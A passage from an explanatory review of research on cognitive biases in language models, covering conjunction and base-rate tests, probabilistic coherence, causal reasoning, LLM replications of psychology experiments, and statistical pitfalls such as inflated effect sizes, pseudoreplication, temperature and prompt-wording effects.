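| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 (−3.9 to 0.4) | −3.9 (−6.3 to −2.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.1) | −3.8 (−6.4 to −1.9) |
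| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.1 (−1.0 to 1.5) | −3.3 (−5.6 to −1.5) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −1.1 (−2.1 to −0.2) | −4.5 (−7.3 to −2.3) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.6 (3.2 to 17.1) | −7.8 (−12.5 to −4.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 (8.0 to 19.1) | −2.8 (−7.5 to 1.4) |

When the two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, rated each statement separately, they rated the combination well above B on average. Noise that affects all statements equally would not by itself push the combination's average above B's, so this is evidence of a real conjunction bias, unless the models' answers about combinations are much noisier than their other answers. The bias disappeared from the averages when the models could see the statements side by side.

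The other models did not clearly break the rule on average, but they could still be biased. The correct difference is below zero, because Tomasz could drive a truck without being a birdwatcher, so a model can overrate the combination and still score below zero. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini rated the combination 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to B, when they answered separately. This shift is statistically reliable and in the same direction as the human bias, but smaller than the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect that matters. An average over 20 sketches can also hide violations in some of them. No people answered these questions.

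Jhang also tested whether models neglect base rates. In 20 scenarios, the models learned how common something was (1%, 10% or 30%) and how accurate a test for it was, and judged its probability after a positive result. If the test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, the correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. To measure how much the models used the base rate, Jhang fitted

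log-odds of the answer = intercept + slope × log-odds of the base rate

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln[p / (1 − p)]. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a slope of 1, and someone who ignores the base rate has a slope of 0. All six configurations in the table had slopes between 1.000 and 1.002, with average errors of at most 0.02 percentage points.

These results show that the models could do the calculation when the prompt set out all the numbers clearly, but not that they would use base rates in less tidy situations. Jhang put similar problems into prose and gave them to five models. When the models gave a single estimate, gpt-oss-120b, which could reason first, was off by less than 0.1 points. The four models without reasoning were off by 11 to 26 points, and Qwen3-8B, which had been nearly perfect on the tidy problems, did worst. Some prompts asked for answers on unusual scales,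 such as 0 to 13, which may have added to the errors.

Even errors this large do not establish base-rate neglect, because an average error doesn't show whether the answers were too high or too low. When Qwen3-8B answered on a scale of 0 to 100, 14 of its 32 answers roughly matched a percentage from the story. The model would be neglecting the base rate if it copied the test's accuracy, but not if it copied the base rate itself, which would mean ignoring the test. In a later experiment, asking four models for the arithmetic before the answer cut their average error from 5.1 to 0.8 points, which suggests that they often hadn't done the calculation.

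GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not take the prose test, so their perfect scores may not extend to it. Another reason for caution comes from *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), which tested eight models with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 96% on textbook probability exercises but 59% on problems chosen because intuitive answers to them tend to be wrong. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on those problems, with 84%.

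### Separating noise from lasting incoherence

Jhang's main analysis used one answer to each question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked some questions in three different wordings, to find out how much of a model's incoherence was random. The test uses the law of total probability, which says that a direct estimate should equal one built up from separate cases. In one type of question, a source reports a claim, and the model has to judge from the source's record whether it is careful or careless. The probability that the claim is true should then be

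P(true) = P(careful) × P(true if careful) + P(careless) × P(true if careless)

Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a source is careful. It also estimates that the source's claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. If the model answers 80% when asked directly how likely the claim is to be true, the gap is 6 points, or 0.34 in log-odds, the scale Potash uses. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

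A model whose gaps under the three wordings are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 is inconsistent from one wording to the next, but its average gap is zero. A model with gaps of +0.3, +0.2 and +0.4 has an incoherence that rewording does not remove. Potash estimates the size of this persistent part as

persistent gap = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

where r̄ is a question's average gap over the three wordings, and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over all questions. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains in an average of three answers. If the result under the root is negative, Potash counts the persistent gap as zero.

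| Model | Average size of gap, one wording | Noise between wordings | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | −0.11 |
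| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | +0.14 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap with one wording, so asking each question once would have made them look equally incoherent. Most of GLM's incoherence was noise, which averaging several answers would reduce, while much more of Gemini's incoherence persisted.

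Persistent incoherence counts as a cognitive bias only if it has a predictable direction, and these gaps mostly varied from question to question. Overall, Claude Haiku's direct answers tended to be slightly higher than the ones built up from cases, while Gemini's tended to be slightly lower. Potash had no human participants, so the results cannot show whether people would have similar gaps. Within every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two very different estimates of one probability cannot both be right.

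### Two causes of one effect

Researchers can also test whether judgments about causes are coherent. Suppose a car won't start, and the reason could be a flat battery or an empty tank. Finding that the tank is empty should make a flat battery seem less likely, because the empty tank already accounts for the problem. This is called *explaining away*, and people usually do too little of it. If the two causes are independent, an empty tank should not affect the estimate for the battery before anyone has tried to start the car. People often change their estimate anyway, which is called a *Markov violation*.

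Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, for both biases. The human answers came from 48 New York University students in an experiment Rehder and Waldmann published in 2017. The students read about two causes of one effect in stories about the economy, the weather or society, and answered 11 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Some questions asked how likely the effect was when certain causes were present, and others asked how likely a cause was, given the other cause, the effect or both. The stories did not specify how common the causes were or how strongly they worked, so no single number was correct.

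If C₁ and C₂ are the causes and E is the effect, the two measures are

explaining away = P(C₁ | E, no C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

Markov violation = |P(C₁ | C₂) − P(C₁ | no C₂)|

where the bar inside the brackets means "given". The first should be positive and the second should be zero. Explaining away was only about 0.1 in people, and most models showed much more of it. Most models also had Markov violations close to zero, unlike people, although a minority made the human error. Yet the models' answers rose and fell with people's, with rank correlations of up to about 0.85. Both groups judged the effect more likely when more causes were present, so a model could resemble people across the 11 questions without sharing either bias.

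To find out what assumptions lay behind the answers, Dettki and colleagues fitted a small causal model to each language model and to the students:

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that the effect occurs without either cause. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the effect has a probability of 10% with no cause, 82% with one and 96% with both. A computer searches for the values that bring the formula's predictions closest to the 11 answers. As a check, Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula to ten answers and predicted the eleventh, leaving out each answer in turn. The predictions were good for many models, and for several they were about as good as for people, or better.

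The fitted values suggest another interpretation of the human result. Most language models behaved as if the stated causes nearly always produced the effect and it rarely happened without them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average strength minus b was close to its maximum of 1. People gave more weight than most models did to causes the story did not mention. This matters for explaining away because an effect with many possible causes is weaker evidence for any one of them.

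For instance, if each cause is present half the time, b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the correct explaining-away score under probability theory is 0.35. If b is 0.3 and both strengths are 0.5, the correct score is only 0.12, close to the students' score. Weak explaining away can therefore be rational for someone who expects unmentioned causes. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts did not specify whether to ignore such causes, so people and models may have interpreted the task differently.

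The Markov violations are stronger evidence of a human bias, since the stories presented the causes as independent. The measure ignores the direction of a violation, so noise in the students' answers would push it above zero, but earlier experiments had repeatedly found the same error. Dettki and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so their results do not show how much the models' answers would vary if sampled repeatedly.

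To check whether the models relied on familiar stories or were easily distracted, the researchers also replaced the names of the causes and effects with random strings of letters and digits, and added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. In many other models, the irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away and made Markov violations more common, though still smaller than in people. Chain-of-thought reasoning largely restored explaining away. People were not tested on the altered prompts, so the results show how stable the models' reasoning is, but not whether people would be more or less distracted.

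## Replications of published studies, and why repeated answers are not a sample of people

A researcher can rerun a published experiment instead of writing new questions, replacing the participants' answers with repeated answers from a model and applying the original statistical analysis. The model replicates the study if the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as in the original. This makes it quick to check dozens of findings. But psychologists designed these analyses for samples of different people, and the results can be badly misleading when every answer comes from one model.

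### GPT-3.5 and the "correct answer" effect

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, reran 14 of the 28 published studies that psychologists had repeated in the Many Labs 2 project, often with about 7,000 people each. They left out the other 14, which relied on pictures, comparisons between countries or other features that did not suit a text-only model. They gave each study to GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times at temperature 1.

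They could not analyse six of the 14 as planned, because GPT-3.5 almost always gave the same answer to a key question. They call this the "correct answer" effect, since the model responds to a matter of opinion as if it had one right answer, and they apply the term when at least 99% of the draws agree. The table compares some of these answers with those of the people in Many Labs 2, and the last column shows the results with the options in reverse order.

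| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a film star's kiss to $50, both certain | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers the kiss, each with a 1% chance | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Would let a supermarket commercial use footage of them | 54% | over 99% | 92% |
| Would travel for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would travel for a discount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
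| Says it is permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people | 17% | 0% | under 1% |
| Describes themselves as conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |

Park and colleagues checked nine uniform answers by reversing the order of the options, and three of them changed. GPT-3.5 nearly always described itself as strongly conservative in the original order and as strongly liberal in the reverse order, picking the last option both times. Collecting a thousand answers in only one order would have made its choice of the last option look like a firm political opinion.

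In some of the six studies, the answers were informative even though the planned statistic could not be computed. The discount study tests whether people are more willing to travel for a discount when it is on the cheap item. Many Labs 2 measured this with an odds ratio, which is undefined when everyone travels in both conditions. The difference in the percentage willing to travel can still be calculated. It is zero for GPT-3.5 and 17 percentage points for people, so the model lacks this bias. In the trolley study, 36% of GPT-3.5's answers permitted diverting the trolley towards one person and none permitted pushing someone in front of it, a 36-point difference in the same direction as people's.

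GPT-3.5 replicated three (37.5%) of the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyse. Four of the same eight had replicated with human participants in Many Labs 2. The totals were close, but only two studies replicated in both. The third effect that GPT-3.5 reproduced had come out reversed in Many Labs 2.

The effect sizes matched less closely. People think they are slightly more likely to be called on in class if they have not prepared (d = 0.18), while GPT-3.5 showed a much larger effect in the opposite direction (d = −2.49). People also judge someone who gives an expensive scarf to be more generous than someone who gives a cheap coat, even if the coat costs more. GPT-3.5 did too, but its effect size was 9.25, compared with 0.78 for people.

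### Replications on a larger scale

Later models did better on a much larger set of studies. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals, all based on written scenarios. In the 2025 version, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 replicated 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The rates were lower for studies about race, gender or ethics.

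The models also produced significant effects 68% to 83% of the time when the original study had reported none. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance of existing in people, and a model gives a significant result 77% of the time when the effect exists and 75% of the time when it doesn't. A significant result then raises the chance that the effect exists only to about 51%. If only half of the spurious results point in the direction the researcher predicted, a significant result in that direction raises the chance to about 67%. Some of the original null findings may have been real effects that a small human sample missed, in which case the models' results are stronger evidence than these figures suggest.

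Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, aimed to use models to predict which findings would replicate in people. They gave 14 Many Labs 2 studies to GPT-4o and three small open models. They highlight an F1 score of 0.77 for Mistral 7B at temperature 1. This score combines the share of the model's positive verdicts that were right with the share of replicable studies it identified. The published figures imply that Mistral's answers supported six of 11 usable studies, and that five of those six, and two of the other five, had replicated in people. Predicting that all 11 would replicate would have scored 0.78 and been right about seven studies. Mistral was right about eight, and a difference of one study is too small to show any skill.

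A model can rank effects well and still get their sizes wrong. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4's predicted effects for 70 survey experiments correlated with the human effects at about 0.85 to 0.94. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose predicted effects were all exactly three times too large would still have a correlation of 1.

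In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published studies, including the disease problem, and ran them on ten newer models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Where the human studies had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the results in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size. This suggests that only about a quarter of the results had both the right direction and a size within a factor of two of the published one.

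This is much worse than the success rate of Cui and colleagues' models, but the two sets of studies are very different. Many of those in Liu and colleagues' set are games between players or questions about other people, and several of the models are small. Their comparison with the original human effects is also debatable. The disease problem's original effect size was 1.05, about three times the average of 0.31 in a later review of framing studies. A model with an effect of 0.4 would therefore count as far too weak, although it might be close to what most people show.

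The operations-management study by Zhang and colleagues has a better basis for comparison, because several laboratories had recently repeated its nine experiments with consistent results. The largest Qwen2.5 model replicated seven of the nine, GPT-4 six and the smallest Qwen2.5 model three. The models generally did better on experiments with a single decision-maker than on those in which several participants influence one another.

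In one of the hard experiments, customers see how long they would have to wait for a product. The wait depends on how many earlier customers ordered it. If some of them knew the product's quality, a short wait suggests low quality, as an empty restaurant does, and a long wait suggests high quality. No model reproduced both effects. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's purchase rate at a one-week wait fell from 100% to 12%, as it should, but the model did not treat long waits as a good sign. DeepSeek-V3's purchase rate at a three-week wait rose from 1% to 89%, but it nearly always bought when the wait was short. An average over the whole experiment would not show that the two models failed in opposite ways.

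The written reasoning of Llama 3.3 70B may help explain why the models' answers varied less than people's. The pattern in that reasoning most consistently associated with a poor match to human behavior was deciding to repeat the same action because the situation was uncertain. People, by contrast, keep adjusting their orders and bids after good and bad outcomes, often when they would do better not to change them.

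### How uniform answers inflate effect sizes

Much of the exaggeration comes from Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation of the answers.

Suppose a change of wording raises ratings by half a point, both in people and in a model. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the human effect size is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, its effect size is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The model's effect size is 20 times as large because its ratings hardly vary.

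Both figures are calculated correctly. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random person who saw the second wording gives a higher rating than one who saw the first about 57% of the time. With a d of 5, the second rating is higher almost every time. A large d therefore shows that the two sets of answers barely overlap, but it doesn't show that the wording had a large influence.

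Saynova and colleagues ran their models at several temperatures and found some extreme effect sizes. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, where the answers varied least, 12 effects were larger than 4, and the largest was 21.6. They report that no effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeded 2.0, though Park and colleagues list one original effect, from the trolley study, at 2.5. Most of the models' effects shrank as the temperature rose. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant effect in the expected direction into a significant effect in the opposite direction.

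Low variation also makes tiny differences statistically significant. With 500 answers in each condition and a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.02 points is more than three standard errors from zero. With the human standard deviation of 2, the same difference would be less than a sixth of a standard error. This may help explain why models so often showed effects where people had shown none. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models' data may simply be cleaner, but cleaner data from a model gives a precise estimate only of the model's tendency, not of a human one.

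The models' effects were two to three times as large as the human ones on the Fisher z scale, which transforms a correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]. Here r is the correlation between the condition and the answer, and it depends on both the difference between conditions and how much the answers vary within each one. A human correlation of 0.20 gives a z of about 0.20, and 2.5 times that z corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Some of the increase could come from a stronger response to the experiment and some from more uniform answers, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

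The problem does not affect all models equally. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 Americans who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw the headlines with an AI-generated label such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". The labels explained about 0.3% of the variance in the human ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's ratings and 17% in those of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. A share of variance is again relative to the spread of the answers, so it does not measure how many points the labels moved the ratings.

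For another effect, Hoq and Weninger do give the difference in points, so readers can judge how close each model came to the human result. People rated headlines that favoured their own political side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2 and practically zero for Llama.

The remedy is to report the raw difference beside d, with the standard deviations of both groups. Dividing both differences by the human standard deviation also helps. In the half-point example, people and the model would then both score 0.25, and the difference in spread would be a separate result.

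### A thousand answers to five questions

Suppose a researcher tests a bias with five items and takes 200 draws of each. The spreadsheet has 1,000 rows, and a standard test will treat them as 1,000 independent observations. But answers to the same item resemble one another. *Within-item correlation* measures this as the share of all the variation that comes from differences between items. If it is 0.5, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

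effective number = total answers / [1 + (draws per item − 1) × within-item correlation]

or 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), which is about 10. The true standard error is therefore about ten times as large as the one the standard test reports. More draws would barely help, since even a million draws of each item would still be worth only 10 independent answers. Spreading the 1,000 answers over 100 items, with ten draws of each, would make them worth about 180.

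The figure of 10 applies to claims about the bias in general. If the claim is only about these five items, the draws are independent as long as each starts a new conversation. Similarly, a claim about language models in general requires a sample of models, however many draws are taken from GPT-4.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) calls it pseudoreplication to analyse single answers as if each came from an independent participant. Psychologists know this problem from reading experiments, where someone who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations but is still one person.

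The simplest remedy is to make the item the unit of analysis, which means calculating one bias effect per item and treating those effects as the data. Suppose each of five items has 100 draws under each wording, and the bias effects are 30, 10, −5, 20 and 5 percentage points, for an average of 12. Analyzing the individual draws would give a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 18 points, which looks like solid evidence of a bias. If the researcher analyzes the five effects instead, the interval runs from −5 to 29 points, so other items of the same kind might show no bias on average.

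A *mixed model* keeps all the answers but estimates how much the items differ:

answer = b₀ + b₁ × wording + uᵢ + vᵢ × wording + noise

Here b₁ is the average bias effect, uᵢ is how far item i's answers lie above or below the average, and vᵢ is how far its bias effect lies above or below b₁. Researchers often leave out vᵢ, which assumes that the wording affects every item equally. That assumption is false in the example above, so the interval would again be too narrow. Lin's sample code includes only uᵢ, but in a note Lin recommends adding vᵢ when the condition varies within items.

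Researchers can instead keep a simple analysis and use *clustered standard errors* to correct its confidence interval for the grouping. They can also resample whole items, with all their draws, thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Neither method works well with only a few groups. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models only. When two models answer the same items, comparing them item by item is better because differences in item difficulty cancel out.

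Analyses of human data need the same care. Hoq and Weninger allowed for differences between participants and between headlines when they analysed political sides, but their analysis of the labels included only the label and the participant's political affiliation. They report a significant effect that explains 0.3% of the variance. An effect that small would be far from significant with 522 independent observations, so the test seems to have counted every rating as a separate observation.

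Even when a study treats its items correctly, repeated answers from a model are not equivalent to answers from different people. On a single question, a model that wavers between two options can produce the same split of answers as a group of people who firmly disagree. But separate conversations with the model lack the differences between people that persist from one question to the next. Studies that relate one answer to another, such as whether people who are easily disgusted also judge others more harshly, depend on those differences.

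### What a higher temperature can change

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) tested whether raising the temperature helps when a model's answers vary too little. They showed 108 people sentences saying, for example, that even Mike or only Mike can bake a cake, and asked them to rate the person's ability from 1 to 5. "Even Mike" suggests that Mike is not much of a baker. People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". Llama 3.3 70B, sampled 20 times per prompt at temperature 1, averaged 1.41 for "even" and answered 5 every time for "only".

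Brousse and Radpour then varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for some of the sentences, and the answers remained highly stable. This can happen when a model strongly favors one answer. Under the formula for temperature, if a model gives "5" a probability of 99.99% at temperature 1 and one other answer the rest, "5" still has a probability of 99% at temperature 2. People who choose 4 where others choose 5 may understand the sentence differently, whereas raising the temperature only adds noise to a single judgment.

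When an answer is a single word or number, temperature also cannot change which answer is most likely. If 70% of people gamble and a model takes the safe option 90% of the time, raising the temperature moves the model toward a 50/50 split, which is random guessing, but never makes gambling the more likely choice.

Raising the temperature can also change the size of the bias. Suppose a model chooses the certain programme in the disease problem 95% of the time when the wording is about lives saved and 60% when it is about deaths. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these shares to 81% and 55%, which shrinks the bias from 35 points to 26. If the shares start at 99.99% and 99%, the same change increases the bias from 1 point to 8. The temperature therefore affects both the numerator and the denominator of an effect size. A researcher who adjusts it to get more human-looking variation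 may create or remove part of the effect.

Still, a higher temperature sometimes brought a model's answers closer to people's in the operations-management experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B at temperatures from 0.5 to 4, with different rules for excluding unlikely words. The best settings reduced the Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the reduction was 4% to 51%. In one inventory task, a higher temperature spread the model's orders over more of the range that people used. In seven of the nine experiments, the tuned Qwen2.5-32B was about as close to people as GPT-4 and the largest Qwen model were at their default settings.

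This does not contradict the result for "even" and "only". The question of how many units to order has many reasonable answers, and if a model gives several of them some probability, a higher temperature can make its responses more varied. Temperature has little effect when the model gives almost all the probability to one answer.

The improvement is hard to use in practice, though. Zhang and colleagues found the best settings by comparing the model's answers with human answers, which a researcher planning a new experiment does not have. The best temperature also differed between experiments. Qwen2.5-32B matched the largest Qwen model at a temperature of 3 in an experiment about contracts, but needed 3.5 or 4 in one about auctions. At temperatures above 1.5, the model often failed to produce usable numbers. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts at each answer and excluded runs that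 still failed from the comparison. Saynova and colleagues had the same difficulty at a temperature of 1.5, where only five of their 14 studies remained usable for Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B.

Describing a different person in each prompt is a more promising source of variety, because the description can affect all of that simulated person's answers. *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, by Wong and Maier, reports pilot results from rerunning Many Labs 2 with and without such personas, which included personality traits as well as demographic details. Personas made the variance of the answers 2.4 times as large on average. The models' results agreed with those of Many Labs 2 in 37.5% of studies with personas and 7.7% without, so most disagreed even with personas. These percentages appear to represent 6 of 16 studies and 1 of 13, which would mean that the two sets of studies were not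 identical.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, telling models to act as a human participant did not improve their agreement with the human findings. Adding demographic details raised a measure of agreement by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a life story made no difference on average, as it improved agreement on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and worsened it on 11. Some answers stay the same even when the described person changes. Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the trolley question 982 times, each time assigning it a random age, race, religion and education, and every answer was that pushing the man was wrong.

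Personas may also produce the wrong kind of variety. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 16 demographic identities, with 3,200 human participants, in which models portrayed members of a group as more alike than they are. A simulated sample can then have about the right overall spread because overly large differences between groups offset overly small differences within them.

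## Prompt wording, researchers' choices and memorised tests

Besides setting the temperature and any persona, a researcher has to word the prompt, order the answer options and decide how to treat answers that a program cannot read. Two researchers can make different but equally defensible choices and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Both conclusions may be wrong if the model memorised the test during training.

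### One study run 252 ways

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much such choices can change a result. The human data came from 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated these people with nine models, varying the temperature or reasoning effort, how much information the prompt contained about each person, and whether it presented the questions singly, one questionnaire at a time or all at once. This gave 252 configurations.

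Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 among the people and at between −0.40 and 0.78 among the simulated people. GPT-3.5 came closest to the human figure, with 0.24, when it was given a full description of each person, was asked one question at a time and ran at temperature 1. Changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at temperature 0, zero at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Some of this variation is chance. A correlation based on 85 simulated people has a standard error of about 0.1, so chance alone would probably spread the results from about −0.1 to 0.5. The actual range was about twice as wide, so the settings must have mattered too.

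The human correlation is also uncertain. When Cummins split the 85 people at random into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically differed from the human correlation by 0.26. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did, although on average only 45% of the configurations came that close. A researcher who picks the configuration after seeing the results can therefore almost always report a simulation that matches people as well as other people do.

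That success may not carry over to other people. Cummins chose the configuration that best fitted one half of the people, for whom it gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with the human correlation of 0.165. For the other half, it gave −0.02, compared with the human correlation of 0.36.

In a second experiment, Cummins applied the same approach to a published result. Argyle and colleagues had used GPT-3 to simulate respondents to an American election survey, predicting each answer from the person's other answers, and found that the simulated answers were related to one another much as the real ones were. Cummins measured how strongly each pair of questions was associated in the human data and in the simulated data, then correlated the two sets of figures. The correlation was 0.72 for the original simulation. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents, and the 53 that gave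 enough usable answers produced correlations between 0.23 and 0.84. The best was GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full information about each person, which had done rather badly in the first experiment at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires.

Both experiments measured attitudes rather than cognitive biases, so the range from 0.23 to 0.84 doesn't show how much a framing or anchoring effect would vary. A setting that raises every answer by the same amount doesn't change the measured bias effect, but one that makes the model more or less sensitive to the wording does. Choosing a configuration after seeing the results is just as dangerous in bias studies, because the danger doesn't depend on what the researcher is measuring.

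### A preference for one end of the scale

Some models tend to choose one end of a scale, or one option label, regardless of the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this tendency in 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models, using a personality questionnaire and 24 measures of risk-taking. Some of the risk-taking measures were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries.

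The personality questionnaire contains items that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If F is the average answer to the first kind of item, R is the average answer to the second kind and m is the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + ½(F − R)

preference for one end = ½(F + R) − m

A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both kinds of item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a preference of +1 for the upper end of the scale. This model would appear anxious in a study that used only the "worry" items.

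People who agreed more with one kind of item agreed less with the other, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 for the five personality traits. Across the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the preference for one end accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Proprietary models showed about half as much of this preference as open ones, but still more than the average person. The problem was worse on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaire. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to seek risk.

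If paired prompts keep the options in the same order, a fixed preference for B affects both versions, so it cannot create a difference between them, but it can hide one. Suppose a change of wording triples the odds that a model picks the certain programme. If the model has no preference for a position, the programme's share of choices might rise from 50% to 75%, a bias effect of 25 points. If the model also favours the first option strongly enough to multiply its odds by 20, the share rises only from 95% to 98% when the certain programme comes first, and from 5% to 13% when it comes second.

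Researchers usually correct for this by running both orders and averaging the results. In this example the average is about 6 points, so a bias that would be 25 points in a model without the preference still looks small. Comparing the odds within each order would recover the full bias, because the wording triples the odds in both. Researchers should report the results for each order as well as the average.

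The direction of the answer scale can matter as much as the order of options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half of the simulated answers to survey questions, and the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. The model, Phi-3-mini, is small, which may partly explain the large shift. Such effects are generally modest in human surveys.

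Offering answer options can change the result. Avena and colleagues gave models most of their counterintuitive probability problems in both multiple-choice and open form, and the models did worse on the open questions. The researchers suggest that having the correct answer among the options can point a model towards the right method.

The answer format does not always matter, however. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters and asked how it would handle emotions in 500 scenarios. In one run the model chose one of three strategies, and in another it rated each from 1 to 5. Every significant link between a character's personality and the strategy had the same direction in both runs.

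### Equivalent wordings and irrelevant text

A model's answers vary from run to run, so an answer that changes under a new wording might also have changed if the original wording had been repeated. *BiAxisBias* (2026) separates the two causes. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with a series of statements, using different but equivalent wordings. An average of 10.5% of the answers changed at least once across three wordings, compared with 6.25% across three repeats of one wording. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was therefore random variation, and a study that reported only the 10.5% would have exaggerated the effect of wording.

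Rewording may also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) examined how a model's decision in a moral dilemma changes when the model is told who one of the people is. The study gave six models 20 of the dilemmas in several alternative wordings. The size of the shift varied, but the information still counted against the person far more often than in their favour.

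Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can also affect results. Lin cites a study by Oh and Demberg in which models' moral judgments fluctuated dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". In the bias tests by Knipper and colleagues, a more detailed prompt reduced most of the eight biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased one by up to 8.8%, so no single level of detail would be fair for all eight.

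Tests that add irrelevant text to a prompt need a control with neutral text added. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short everyday stories, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell for example, before moral dilemmas. They ran both orders of the options and averaged the results. In clear-cut dilemmas, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by up to 30 points compared with no story, but by no more than 9 points compared with a neutral story about something like getting ready for work. At least two-thirds of the largest drop therefore came from adding any story at all, rather than from the story being unpleasant. The 30-point drop was in Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Similarly, in an anchoring test, if only one version of a question contains an extra sentence with a number in it, the other version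 needs an extra sentence too.

### Personas and missing answers

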